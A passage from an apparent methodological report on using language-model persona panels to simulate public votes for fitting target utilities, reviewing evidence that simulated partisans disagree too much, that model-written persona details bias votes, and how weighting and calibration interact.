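Adding independents to the assembly moves the panel share little when their support falls about halfway between the parties', as group C's did in the railway vote. But on a question such as whether new parties should find it easier to get on the ballot, half of each party and 70 per cent of independents might say yes. Adding independents would then raise the panel share by 7 or 8 points, depending on which of Clinton's two benchmarks for party is used. The missing independents could therefore matter most on questions where the two parties agree, which a designer looking only for partisan disputes would overlook.

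Other parts of election polling have no counterpart in a target utility. Pollsters adjust for likely voters by predicting who will turn out, but the designer of a target utility has to decide whether non-voters should count. Clinton could drop undecided respondents, but when personas are forced to choose, every undecided persona is counted as a vote.

An election also shows which polls were closest, although this is a limited guide to which will be closest in the next one. Pasek and colleagues found that firms with detailed turnout models, many of which use voting history, did somewhat better in 2024. In *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, Morris (2026) found that the models that relied most on past voting appeared to do worst in the 2026 midterms. Polls had Democrats ahead by about 9 points in the national House vote, but Democrats were on course to win by about 14.

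No later count can show the correct utility of a railway or a clean river, so the designer has to justify the party weights by the target's purpose, including the period it is meant to cover. A target for a particular year should use that year's party shares. For a model that will be used for several years, an average over a longer period makes more sense, because Good Authority's *The perfectly predictable pattern in partisanship* finds that shifts in party identification are often temporary.

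## Simulated citizens who follow their party too closely

Party weights have a larger effect when the gap between the parties is larger. If a panel's simulated Democrats and Republicans disagree more than real ones do, the weights will have too large an effect, even if they are correct. Simulated panels usually exaggerate this disagreement on political questions.

### How far apart the simulated parties are

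In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) copied the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real survey respondents into personas, then asked language models the same survey questions. Each simulated sample had the same make-up as the human one, so any difference between them came from the answers.

They used three US surveys. One asked online workers about climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, another was the 2024 General Social Survey, and the last asked about federal spending. The three models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol and two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B. In the table, 1 means the simulated figure equals the human one.

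| Model and survey | Party gap | Spread within parties | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online workers | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, federal spending | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, online workers | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, federal spending | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
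| GPT-6.1-Sol, online workers | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |
| One human sample against another | 0.98 to 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.20 |

The last row compares separate groups of real respondents in the same way. Their party gaps differed by at most 9 per cent, so chance differences between samples can't explain the other rows. GPT-6.1-Sol had the largest excess, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which may have made its answers more uniform.

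The effect of party weights depends on the gap between party averages. The share of variance explained by party depends on that gap too, but it also rises when the members of each party become more alike. Suppose party explains 10 per cent of the variance among real people. Shrinking the spread within parties to 0.41 of its human size would raise that share to 40 per cent, even with the gap unchanged. Party would then explain four times as much of the variance as it does among real people, although the panel would still respond correctly to party weights. Widening the gap 2.23 times as well would raise the share to 77 per cent.

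The simulated answers were also too consistent across topics. Opinions on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as among real people. Changing the party weights would therefore tend to move many outcomes at once towards one party's programme, whereas a real public would shift a lot on some issues and hardly at all on others.

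### What a wider gap does to the target

In this illustrative example, 60 per cent of real Democrats and 40 per cent of real Republicans prefer a tram line to a tax cut, compared with 68 and 32 per cent of simulated ones. The simulated gap between the parties is 1.8 times the human one, near the middle of Bang and colleagues' range. Moving ten points of weight from Republicans to Democrats raises support by 2.0 points among real people and 3.6 points in the simulated panel. Starting from equal weights, the utility gap between the two options grows by 0.07 with the human shares and 0.13 with the simulated ones. If the utility curve has a slope of 0.25, an exchange rate based on this pair would rise by a third with the human shares and two thirds with the simulated ones.

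The excess can also change which results look safe. The next table widens the gap by the same factor for three levels of support, in a population with only two parties:

| Real support, Democrats and Republicans | Simulated support | Democratic weight at which the real majority changes | Same weight in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.65 and 0.45 | 0.73 and 0.37 | 25% | 36% |
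| 0.75 and 0.55 | 0.83 and 0.47 | None | 8% |

In the last row, most people in both parties want the tram, so no party weights can reverse the result. The simulated votes still fail the unanimity test, so a designer who tests a target on them may wrongly conclude that different weights could reverse it.

Bang and colleagues measured differences between average answers on survey scales, so applying the published ratios to paired outcomes is an inference. A forced choice can turn a mild difference into a complete split. If every Democratic persona chose 5 on a seven-point scale and every Republican persona chose 3, the parties would be only two points apart, but on the corresponding pair all the Democratic personas might choose one outcome and all the Republican personas the other. The ratio also can't hold for the most divisive pairs. If real support is 80 per cent in one party and 20 per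 cent in the other, a gap 1.8 times as large would be 108 points, which is more than the maximum of 100.

### The model behind the simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues simulated Americans with Llama 3.3 70B, which Bang and colleagues did not test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested it and three other models in *When Synthetic Users Fail*. They took ten questions from the General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, and put each question to about 100 personas.

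Their stereotyping index compares how strongly group membership predicts answers in the model and among people. They write η² for the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups. It is 0 if knowing someone's group says nothing about the answer and 1 if the group determines the answer completely. The index is

Δη² = η²(model) − η²(people)

so a positive value means that the model ties answers to groups too closely.

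The largest differences reported for the United States involve political views, measured from liberal to conservative rather than by party. Political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67 per cent in the simulated answers. For attitudes to traditional gender roles, they explained about 10 per cent of the variation among real people and 60 to 69 per cent in the simulated answers. The exaggeration was much smaller for most combinations of question and group, and the median index on the US questions was about 0.10 or lower for every model.

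Asking Llama 3.3 70B for a probability for every option, instead of a single answer, reduced the median exaggeration from 0.051 to 0.031 on the US questions and from 0.136 to 0.054 on the World Values Survey. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change increased the median on the US questions from 0.081 to 0.104.

Llama's US figures are weak evidence. The index can use only questions with ordered answers, and just three of the ten US questions have them. Chen and colleagues also calculated the human figures from thousands of respondents but the model's from only about 100 per question. Even if answers had nothing to do with politics, seven political groups would explain about 6 per cent of the variation in a sample of 100 by chance. They describe no correction for this bias, and resampling the same personas doesn't remove it. Chance could account for much of a median of 0.051, though not for the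 result on banks.

The same problem affects their measure of gaps. On the US questions, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.3 to 4.1 times the human gap, depending on the model. But with 14 personas in each of seven groups, chance alone would produce a gap of about 36 percentage points on an evenly split question. Bang and colleagues avoided this bias by comparing samples of equal size, so their ratios are a better guide.

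The size of the party gap in the assembly is therefore unknown. The personas included a party but no ideology, which might make the gap smaller than in Bang and colleagues' tests. The instruction that Republicans should not be moderate could widen the gap, and the one that Democrats should not be far left could narrow it.

### Why groups can be both too uniform and too far apart

Other researchers warn that language models flatten groups, meaning either that members of the same group answer too much alike or that different groups answer too similarly. Only the second claim conflicts with an exaggerated party gap.

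There is strong evidence that simulated answers vary too little within groups. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study in which simulated answers varied less than human ones on 154 of 164 measures. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama models gave more uniform answers on abortion and immigration than real Americans in the same demographic groups. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Korean personas chose a first and second priority from eight or nine options. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

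Llama 3.3 70B has this fault too. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) had six models answer 100 questions from each of two US surveys and compared whole sets of answers. Llama's simulated respondents clustered around typical people and left out unusual ones. They were unusually close to some real respondent, at 0.72 and 0.85 times the normal distance between real people. But the real respondents who were hardest to match were about 1.28 times as far from any simulated respondent as from another real person.

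In a forced choice, more uniform answers within each group can widen or narrow the gap between two groups. If 60 per cent of one party and 40 per cent of the other prefer an outcome, and every persona gives its party's majority answer, the gap grows from 20 points to 100. If the real figures are 80 and 60 per cent, the gap shrinks from 20 points to zero.

A milder version doubles each party's distance from an even split on the Thurstonian scale. These figures are illustrative, and the last two columns show the effect of moving ten points of weight, from an equal split, towards the party with more support:

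| Real shares | Simulated shares | Real gap, points | Simulated gap, points | Change in utility gap, real | Change in utility gap, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.69 and 0.31 | 20 | 39 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.99 and 0.85 | 20 | 14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.9995 and 0.98 | 10 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The simulated gap between parties is too wide in the first row and too narrow in the other two. The utility gap still moves too much in every row, because small changes in a lopsided vote have a large effect on utility. So a simulated panel can differ too little by party and still produce a target that is too sensitive to party weights.

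The Korean personas exaggerated one difference between men and women and nearly erased another. Asked whether the government should help families with tax breaks or cash, 57 per cent of real men and 56 per cent of real women chose tax breaks. Among the personas, 19 per cent of men and 3 per cent of women did, which widened the gap from 1 point to 16. Asked whether to promote flexible work or raise parental-leave pay, 53 per cent of real men and 69 per cent of real women chose flexible work. Almost every persona of either sex chose it, leaving a gap of 1 point instead of 16.

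A model may be giving the answer it associates most strongly with each profile, and Chen and colleagues offer a similar explanation. The typical Democrat and the typical Republican would then give different answers where the training text contains a well-known party line, but might give the same answer where it doesn't. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this account. When a model gave free associations to unfamiliar images, its answers were too alike within each group but, like people's answers, barely differed between groups. The prompts contained only a group label, so more detailed personas might have varied more.

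Leaving party out of the profile does not produce realistic disagreement. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* also tested 256 US personas whose profiles had no field for party. With GPT-6-sol, 97 per cent supported the first position on abortion and 100 per cent supported the first position on environmental regulation, compared with 61 per cent for each in a Pew survey. When 97 per cent of a panel agrees, doubling the weight of any one group can't change the share by more than 3 points. Such a panel appears robust to demographic weights because the model has removed most of the disagreement.

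We can infer that a target fitted to simulated votes will probably depend too much on party weights in familiar partisan disputes. For other outcomes, the panel share may depend too little on any weights.

### Matching the simulated answers to real ones

Weighting corrects how much each group counts, so correcting its members' answers requires a separate step, calibration. Bang and colleagues calibrated each question by moving simulated answers up or down the scale until their distribution matched a human one, while keeping the personas in the same order. They matched the answers of the whole sample in one version, and those of Democrats, independents and Republicans separately in the other. They also adjusted the randomness of answers for some persona types. The table gives the party gap as a multiple of the human gap for the two surveys where they report both versions.

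| Personas and calibration | General Social Survey, Qwen | General Social Survey, Gemma | Federal spending, Qwen | Federal spending, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic, none | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Demographic, whole sample | 1.18 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.78 |
| Demographic with more random answers, whole sample | 0.99 | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.77 |
| First-person backstory, whole sample | 1.37 | 1.91 | 1.64 | 2.11 |
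| Life story, whole sample | 1.12 | 1.52 | 1.26 | 1.71 |
| Individual departures from party, whole sample | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Demographic, within each party | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Another human sample | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

On the General Social Survey, matching the whole sample removed about half of the excess for Qwen's demographic personas but little of it for Gemma's. On the spending survey, it made almost no difference for either model. A panel corrected this way gives the right total only until the party weights change, so a designer who checks it just against national totals would miss the problem.

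Matching within each party necessarily removes the excess, but it requires real answers from each party. A designer who has those answers for a pair of outcomes can calculate the panel share under any party weights without personas. Chen and colleagues' results also favour using real answers. For the US questions, a simple table of what people with similar demographics usually answer predicted individual answers correctly 58.9 per cent of the time, against 56.9 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. For the World Values Survey, the table was correct 38.8 per cent of the time and the model 24.9 per cent.

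Calibration would be more useful if a correction learned from some questions also worked on others. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested this with 15 older models and three surveys. They fitted a regression that converts simulated answer shares into human ones, then applied it to held-out questions. The match with human answers improved in 94.8 per cent of settings, and one to ten examples were often enough to train the correction.

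But applying the same correction to everyone helps some groups and harms others. In a test where the prompts didn't mention world region, the average score for Central Africa rose from 69.7 to 81.1 out of 100, while the score for Northern Europe fell from 86.2 to 84.1. Kambhatla and colleagues suspect that models exaggerate differences between groups. They infer this from a drop in the variability of scores after calibration rather than from measured gaps, so their results don't show whether the correction would fix the party gap on a new question.

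Errors can also remain after answers are calibrated within each party. Bang and colleagues compared the correlations between answers to different questions in the survey of online workers. After this calibration, the error in the correlations was 1.65 for Qwen and 2.64 for Gemma, compared with 1.10 between two human samples. Kumagae and Kaneko matched Llama 3.3 70B's answers to the human distribution for every question, but real respondents who were hard to match were still 15 to 20 per cent too far from any simulated respondent.

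These errors don't affect a panel share weighted by party alone, but they can when the designer also weights by another attribute. Suppose 70 per cent of younger Democrats and 50 per cent of older ones want a tram, and the two age groups are equally large. A calibrated panel could have the correct 60 per cent overall but with the figures for the two age groups swapped. Giving older Democrats more weight would then raise support for the tram when it should fall.

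### Personas with opinions of their own

A designer who has no human answers to match can try to make the personas less partisan, most simply by telling the model that real people hold mixed views. In Bang and colleagues' tests, the gap between parties was 1.39 to 2.23 times the human gap without this instruction and 1.29 to 1.65 times with it. The instruction also made members of each party even more alike. This matters less if the designer needs only the party totals, so the instruction is an easy partial remedy.

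Making each answer more random can also narrow the gap, because random answers pull every group towards the middle. In the table above, the same setting brought Qwen's gap to the human level on one survey, left it 22 per cent too large on the other and hardly affected Gemma. A designer would need human data to choose the right setting for each model and set of questions. Randomness also makes individual personas unreliable. Real people who answered the same questions ten days apart changed sides 8.1 per cent of the time, compared with 14.9 to 18.1 per cent for Qwen's personas under the usual remedies. This matters less for a target utility than the size of the gap, since changes in both directions partly cancel in a large panel.

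Longer descriptions had mixed effects. First-person backstories widened the gap in all four columns of the table, while generated life stories narrowed it in three and widened it slightly in the fourth.

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona stable reasons to differ from its party. It randomly assigns the persona a level of interest in politics, the importance it places on six values such as tradition and security, and departures from the party's usual position on specific issues. A strong Democrat who rarely follows politics might be somewhat more conservative than most Democrats on climate and noticeably more liberal on banks. Personas with little interest in politics depart from their party most often, in line with research on real voters.

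This produced more realistic combinations of opinions, but it overcorrected the party gap. With calibration to the whole sample, the gap fell to between 0.65 and 0.83 times the human size on the two surveys in the table, though it was 1.12 to 1.15 times on the survey of online workers. The size of the gap depends partly on how often the designer makes personas disagree with their party, so that choice can also change the target. The effect didn't spread to issues that the profile left out, so a target covering hundreds of varied outcomes would need a long list of departures from the party's positions for every persona.

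Information from real people can improve the simulation further. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites a study that used transcripts of two-hour interviews as personas. The model predicted the interviewees' survey answers 85 per cent as accurately as they reproduced their own answers later. Collecting such interviews removes much of the saving that made simulation attractive, though one set could be reused for thousands of paired questions.

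### The right members and the wrong answers

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* also tested personas based on real survey respondents. In 2017, South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Citizens gave their opinions, studied the arguments, met for three days and answered again. The researchers built 498 agents from first-wave survey records, chosen to match the panel's combination of initial opinion, sex and age. Each agent received a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion.

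The table shows the percentage who wanted to resume construction, among those who chose a side:

| | At the start | After reading the arguments | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
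| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

All six models used agents with the same profiles, yet their starting results differed by up to 60 points. Claude-Haiku-5.5's starting result was close enough to the real panel's that chance could explain the difference, but after reading the arguments, its agents were nearly 25 points too low. In the end, most agents in every simulated panel favored stopping construction, while the real panel recommended finishing the reactors. The real discussion was much longer and included experts, so the last column is a less fair comparison than the first.

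When two groups of real respondents differed by more than five points, the agents put them in the right order in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. That is far better than on the Korean policy questions described earlier, perhaps because nuclear power has clearer political associations. But the share within each group was still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average, so the total was wrong even with the correct mix of groups and mostly correct rankings.

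Forcing everyone to choose also hides uncertainty. In the real panel, 35.8 per cent were undecided at the start. When agents could answer "undecided", between 11 and 67 per cent did, depending on the model.

The description of the issue also affected the results. All six models could correctly report the real panel's decision when asked directly, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a fictional name for the plant. GPT-6-luna's starting share fell from 69.5 to 43.2 per cent, although the panel's make-up stayed the same.

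## Which facts are put into each persona

The profiles in the nuclear experiment included party but not religion, and another designer might have chosen differently. This choice resembles a pollster's choice of cells, but it can affect the result more because the facts in a persona help produce the answer, while a pollster's cells only sort answers that people have already given.

### Attributes the model never receives

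An attribute that is missing from the prompt can't directly affect a persona's vote. Suppose the designer's file lists every persona's religion, but the prompt mentions only age and sex. A Catholic and an atheist of the same age and sex then get identical prompts, and their votes can differ only by chance. The panel share within a hidden group h is

s(h) = Σ P(z | h) f(z)

where z is the profile in the prompt, P(z | h) is the fraction of the group with that profile, and f(z) is the share of votes for an outcome that the profile produces. Religious groups will differ only as far as they differ in age and sex. If they don't, weighting the votes by religion does nothing at all.

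The simulated US assembly's profiles listed neither education nor religion. Reweighting its votes to the correct number of graduates would capture only the differences that come with graduates' jobs, incomes and other listed attributes, so a small effect would not mean that Americans with and without degrees agree.

Leaving out an attribute can also change the total before weighting. Suppose 20 per cent of churchgoers over 60 want shops to open on Sundays, compared with 70 per cent of other people over 60, and the two groups are equally large. Real support in this age group is 45 per cent. If personas are described only as over 60, a model that always gives the majority answer for a profile will answer no for all of them, so estimated support is zero. If the prompt also states whether each persona goes to church, the model will answer no for churchgoers and yes for the others, so estimated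 support is 50 per cent.

Researchers rarely justify which facts they put into a persona. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used personas and found that most relied on a few sociodemographic attributes. Only 35 per cent discussed whether their personas were representative.

### Facts that a model invents

Official records contain only a few of the facts that go into a persona, so designers often ask a language model to supply the rest. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the personas' votes. They drew 1,000 personas for each US state from census figures, had language models add details in stages, and released about a million of the results.

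| Persona type | What the language model adds to the census attributes |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing |
| Objective | Income, education, occupation and industry, from fixed categories |
| Subjective | Also political affiliation, leisure preferences and other details in its own words |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person |

In one test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and simulated their votes in the 2024 presidential election. The meta personas came closest to the real result. Each addition of model-written content moved the simulated vote further left, until the Democrat won every state. The same shift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, even though those results were probably in the models' training data. It also appeared when other models simulated the votes of the same personas, and prompts that encouraged neutrality did not substantially change it.

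Such an error is much larger than most effects of weighting. In a state where the Democrat actually won 30 per cent of the vote, a simulated Democratic win is wrong by more than 20 points.

Li and colleagues also asked the personas 20 questions outside party politics, one of which is much like a pair of options used to fit a target utility. It offered a choice between a $35,000 car that emits 90 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and a $25,000 car that emits 150. As the model-written content grew, more personas chose the cleaner car. A designer who used such votes to fit an exchange rate between money and emissions would put a higher price on emissions just by having a model write longer personas. Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so the test shows that the votes drifted but not which version of the personas was most accurate.

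Li and colleagues ranked 15 topics by how much the match between simulated and human answers to 500 Pew survey questions varied across the four persona types. A topic's subject is a poor guide to its rank. Views on gender are at one end, next to political views and guns, while gender and leadership is near the other, next to global attitudes and America in 2050. Economic inequality is around the middle.

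One reason for the drift may be that the descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the model wrote more, with many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and little about hardship. People without hardships may well have different politics, but the researchers did not test whether gloomier descriptions would have changed the votes. The longer personas also contained more invented material as well as more detail, so the experiment doesn't show that true details would have had the same effect.

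If a designer lets a model choose the personas' demographic attributes, the model's choices also determine the demographic weights. Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *The Personality Trap*, gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked the models to imagine the person behind each one. GPT-4o made 99 per cent of these people white, 85 per cent agnostic and 0.1 per cent conservative. It made 26 per cent of them women, compared with 91 per cent for GPT-3.5.

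Weighting can't fix a panel in which only a tenth of a per cent of the 826 personas, or about one, is conservative. If a third of the public is conservative, that persona would need a third of the total weight, and the effective sample size would fall from 826 to about nine.

Facts that seem unrelated to politics can also change a population's political mix, because they are linked to political views in the model. When Amidei and colleagues altered the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and impulsiveness, the share of progressives in GPT-4o's population rose from 35 to 98 per cent.

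### Fifteen recorded facts about real people

To separate true details from invented ones, a designer needs profiles of people whose answers are known. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) used answers from 1,000 Americans in a Pew survey on economic inequality and 1,513 in the International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), whose questions covered national identity and citizenship. Eleven open models used eight of each person's answers to predict another, with or without a demographic profile of up to 15 fields.

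The table gives the median model's results on the Pew survey. The second column shows how much adding a profile improved the Brier score, a squared-error measure of individual predictions, with the improvement multiplied by 100. The third column shows how much closer the simulated totals came to the real ones. The last column gives the number of real differences between groups, of five points or more, that the simulated answers clearly reproduced.

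| Profile in the prompt | Gain for individuals | Gain for totals, points | Group differences reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22.6% |
| The person's own, 15 fields | 2.56 | 0.74 | 41.8% |
| The person's own, 10 fields | 2.50 | 1.07 | 40.0% |
| The person's own, 7 fields | 1.77 | 0.43 | 34.5% |
| The person's own, 4 fields | 1.31 | 0.75 | 31.3% |
| A random census record, 10 fields | −1.44 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
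| A random Nemotron persona, 4 fields | −1.49 | 0.77 | 18.0% |
| The same Nemotron persona, 9 fields | −1.16 | −0.53 | 15.5% |

The four-field profile contained region, sex, age and education. The seven-field profile added race, citizenship and place of birth, and the ten-field profile added marital status, employment and income. The last five fields were metropolitan residence, parenthood and three questions about religion. Wang and colleagues always removed fields in these groups, starting with the last five, so their results can't be used to rank individual fields.

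When the researchers removed fields from the profile, the models reproduced 8 to 14 percentage points fewer of the differences between the groups those fields define. For attributes that stayed in the profile, the loss was at most 2.5 points. Without religion, for instance, the median model reproduced 13 per cent of the differences between religious groups, down from 23 per cent. A designer who intends to weight by religion should therefore include it in the prompt.

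The number of fields hardly affected the totals, and a stranger's profile improved them about as much as the person's own. Without a profile, the totals were 22 to 51 points from the real ones, so a one-point improvement left nearly all of the error. The source of the profiles mattered more for some commercial models. Replacing a person's own ten fields with a random census record made GPT-6.1 Terra's totals 1.7 points worse but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

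A further test of seven models is closer to the situation of simulated citizens, who have no earlier answers to draw on. Adding a profile to a prompt that otherwise gave only the question and the country brought the models' totals 10.2 points closer to the Pew results and 7.9 points closer to the ISSP results. Including a persona can therefore matter a lot even where its tenth or fifteenth field makes little difference.

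The audit also found that the median simulated difference between groups was only about a fifth of the real one, whereas the party gaps described earlier were exaggerated. Among Pew respondents, models reproduced 76 per cent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22 per cent of the differences in attitudes, which are closer to what a target utility measures. Real Catholics were 34 points more likely than real atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven of the eleven models, atheists were more likely to say so.

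As with the party gaps, these errors would distort the effect of weighting. If a simulated difference between groups is a fifth of its real size, weighting moves the total only a fifth as far as it should, and if the difference is reversed, weighting moves the total in the wrong direction.

The two sets of findings are compatible. None of the 15 fields was party or ideology, the labels that models seem to exaggerate most. Wang and colleagues also used each model's probabilities for all possible answers, and they note that drawing a single answer could enlarge small differences between groups. Together, the findings suggest that the same panel's results could shift too much when party weights change and too little when weights for religion or race change.

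Another experiment shows how much the demographic label itself affects the answers. The researchers gave the models each person's earlier answers along with a randomly chosen stranger's profile. In reality, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely to own stocks or funds outside a retirement account than people with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. The median model's answers differed by 51 points between these groups when sorted by the income in the prompt, but by 2 points when sorted by the respondents' actual incomes. Simulated citizens have no actual income, so giving high earners more weight gives more weight to whatever the model associates with the words "high earner".

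### Demographic detail beside model, temperature and format

Persona content is one of several choices a designer makes before collecting any votes. The first study in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) simulated 85 real people who had answered two psychological scales, one on whether the world is just and the other on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. It tested 252 configurations of these choices, combining nine models, several settings for temperature or reasoning effort, three levels of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

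The two scales correlated at 0.26 among the real participants and between −0.40 and 0.78 among the simulated ones, depending on the configuration.

To separate the causes, Cummins tested how well each choice predicted a configuration's accuracy. The published test statistics can be converted into the share of the variation between configurations that each choice accounts for:

| Kind of accuracy | Demographic detail | Reasoning model or not | Question format |
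|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking people, just-world scale | 37% | 2% | Under 1% |
| Ranking people, gut feelings | 11% | Under 1% | 3% |
| Spread of answers, just-world scale | 34% | 12% | 1% |
| Spread of answers, gut feelings | Under 1% | 8% | 7% |
| Correlation between the scales | 8% | 1% | 1% |

Demographic detail mattered most in four of the five rows and hardly mattered in the fifth. The model column probably understates the importance of the model, because it only separates reasoning models from the rest and ignores differences within each group. More detail generally helped rank people correctly, but the configurations that most reliably matched the correlation between the scales gave the model little or no demographic information.

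This test did not include temperature, but Cummins gives an example in which only temperature varies. With GPT-3.5, full demographic information and one question at a time, the correlation was 0.17 at temperature 0, 0.00 at 0.5, 0.24 at 1 and −0.18 at 1.5. Some of this variation is probably chance, since a correlation near zero in a sample of 85 has a standard error of about 0.11. But randomness in the replies can't be the main reason for the overall range of correlations, because configurations at temperature 0 covered all of it.

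Using personas at all seems to matter more than the sampling temperature. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (2025), raising the temperature from 0 to 1 without personas brought Qwen2.5-72B closer to human personality scores, with one measure of distance falling from 1.43 to 1.09. Adding personas reduced the distance far more than raising the temperature did.

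Cummins's other study repeated part of a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, in which GPT-3 received most of a respondent's answers to the 2016 American National Election Studies and predicted the missing one. Argyle and colleagues then measured how strongly each pair of variables, such as church attendance and vote, was associated in the simulated data and in the human data. The two sets of associations correlated at 0.72.

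Cummins tried 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen configurations did not produce enough usable answers, often because the model refused to guess someone's race, age or gender. For the other 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. These correlations measure agreement about associations, so they can't be converted into points of panel share.

GPT-3.5 had the highest score, with a temperature of 1.5 and a narrative profile that included all the available answers. Llama 3.3 had the lowest, with a temperature of 0, an interview format and a shorter profile that omitted party, ideology and other political variables. Because these two configurations differed in every choice, the whole difference in score can't be attributed to the profile. Five of the ten best configurations also used the shorter profile.

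A designer also can't copy the settings that performed best in one study. GPT-3.5 with full information and a temperature of 1.5 ranked first in this study, but in the other it was worse than about three quarters of configurations at recovering the correlation between the scales.

### How large the effect of weights is by comparison

None of these experiments also varied the weights, so the comparison has to draw on separate studies. They use different questions and measures, and only the orders of magnitude are worth comparing:

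| Choice | Evidence | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for sex, age and province | Korean personas, none or the April 2026 register | At most 1.8 points |
| Weights for demographics, party and past vote | Clinton's election poll, eleven schemes | About 4 points |
| Profile or no profile | Seven models in the disclosure audit | Error falls by 8 to 10 points |
| Name of the nuclear plant | GPT-6-luna's starting vote | 26 points |
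| Answering model | Six models given the same Korean profiles | Up to 60 points |

Ordinary demographic weights have the smallest of these effects, and even political weights usually matter much less than the choice of model. In the invented vote on the school year, however, including people who support neither party lowered the panel share by 9 points and changed the winner. The weights also matter because they determine whose views count, even if a badly chosen model would distort the result more.

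The sizes are not independent, because the effect of a weight depends on how far apart the personas' votes are, and the persona's contents help to determine that. Suppose a short persona produces 60 per cent support for a policy in group A and 40 per cent in group B, while a longer one produces 75 and 65 per cent:

| | A and B at 50/50 | A and B at 40/60 | Effect of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
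| Short persona | 50% | 48% | −2 points |
| Longer persona | 70% | 69% | −1 point |

The new weights reduced support with either persona, but a designer who changed the weights and the persona together would see support rise from 50 to 69 per cent and might conclude that the weights raised it. A weighting test therefore has to keep the personas, model, temperature, question wording and format the same. Repeating the test with different personas would show whether the effect of the weights depends on the persona design.

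### Stored votes and new votes

Changing the weights also takes much less computation than changing the personas. A designer can reweight stored votes without asking the model again, so the 1.5 million replies in the proposed re-run of the US assembly would be enough to test ten weighting schemes, while testing ten versions of the persona would need about 15 million replies.

Once votes are stored, the designer can weight them by any attribute recorded in the file, including one that a model invented. If the model made too many personas Democrats, the designer can give those personas less weight, as long as there are enough Republicans. But if the model also described every Republican as a cheerful community volunteer, no weighting can remove the effect of that description on the votes. The designer would need new personas and new votes.

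The designer should therefore put every recorded attribute that might later matter for weighting into the prompt before collecting votes. The designer also can't work out from those votes how the panel would have voted without one of the attributes. In the Sunday shopping example, averaging over churchgoers and non-churchgoers gives 50 per cent, which is the panel's total with churchgoing in the prompt. Without that fact, the same panel would have voted unanimously against Sunday opening, but the designer would have to ask again to find this out.

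## The Moral Machine: which preferences survive a change of weights

Real people's choices avoid the errors a model makes when it answers for a group. The largest collection of paired moral choices comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. With so many groups, we can check which preferences have the same direction in all of them.

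### How the website measured nine preferences

In each dilemma, the brakes of a self-driving car fail and it must either stay on course or swerve. Each option kills a different group of characters, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. A session has 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more characters against fewer, young against old, higher social status against lower, fit against large, and women against men. The remaining dilemma is random. The website also varies which group dies if the car stays on course, whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.

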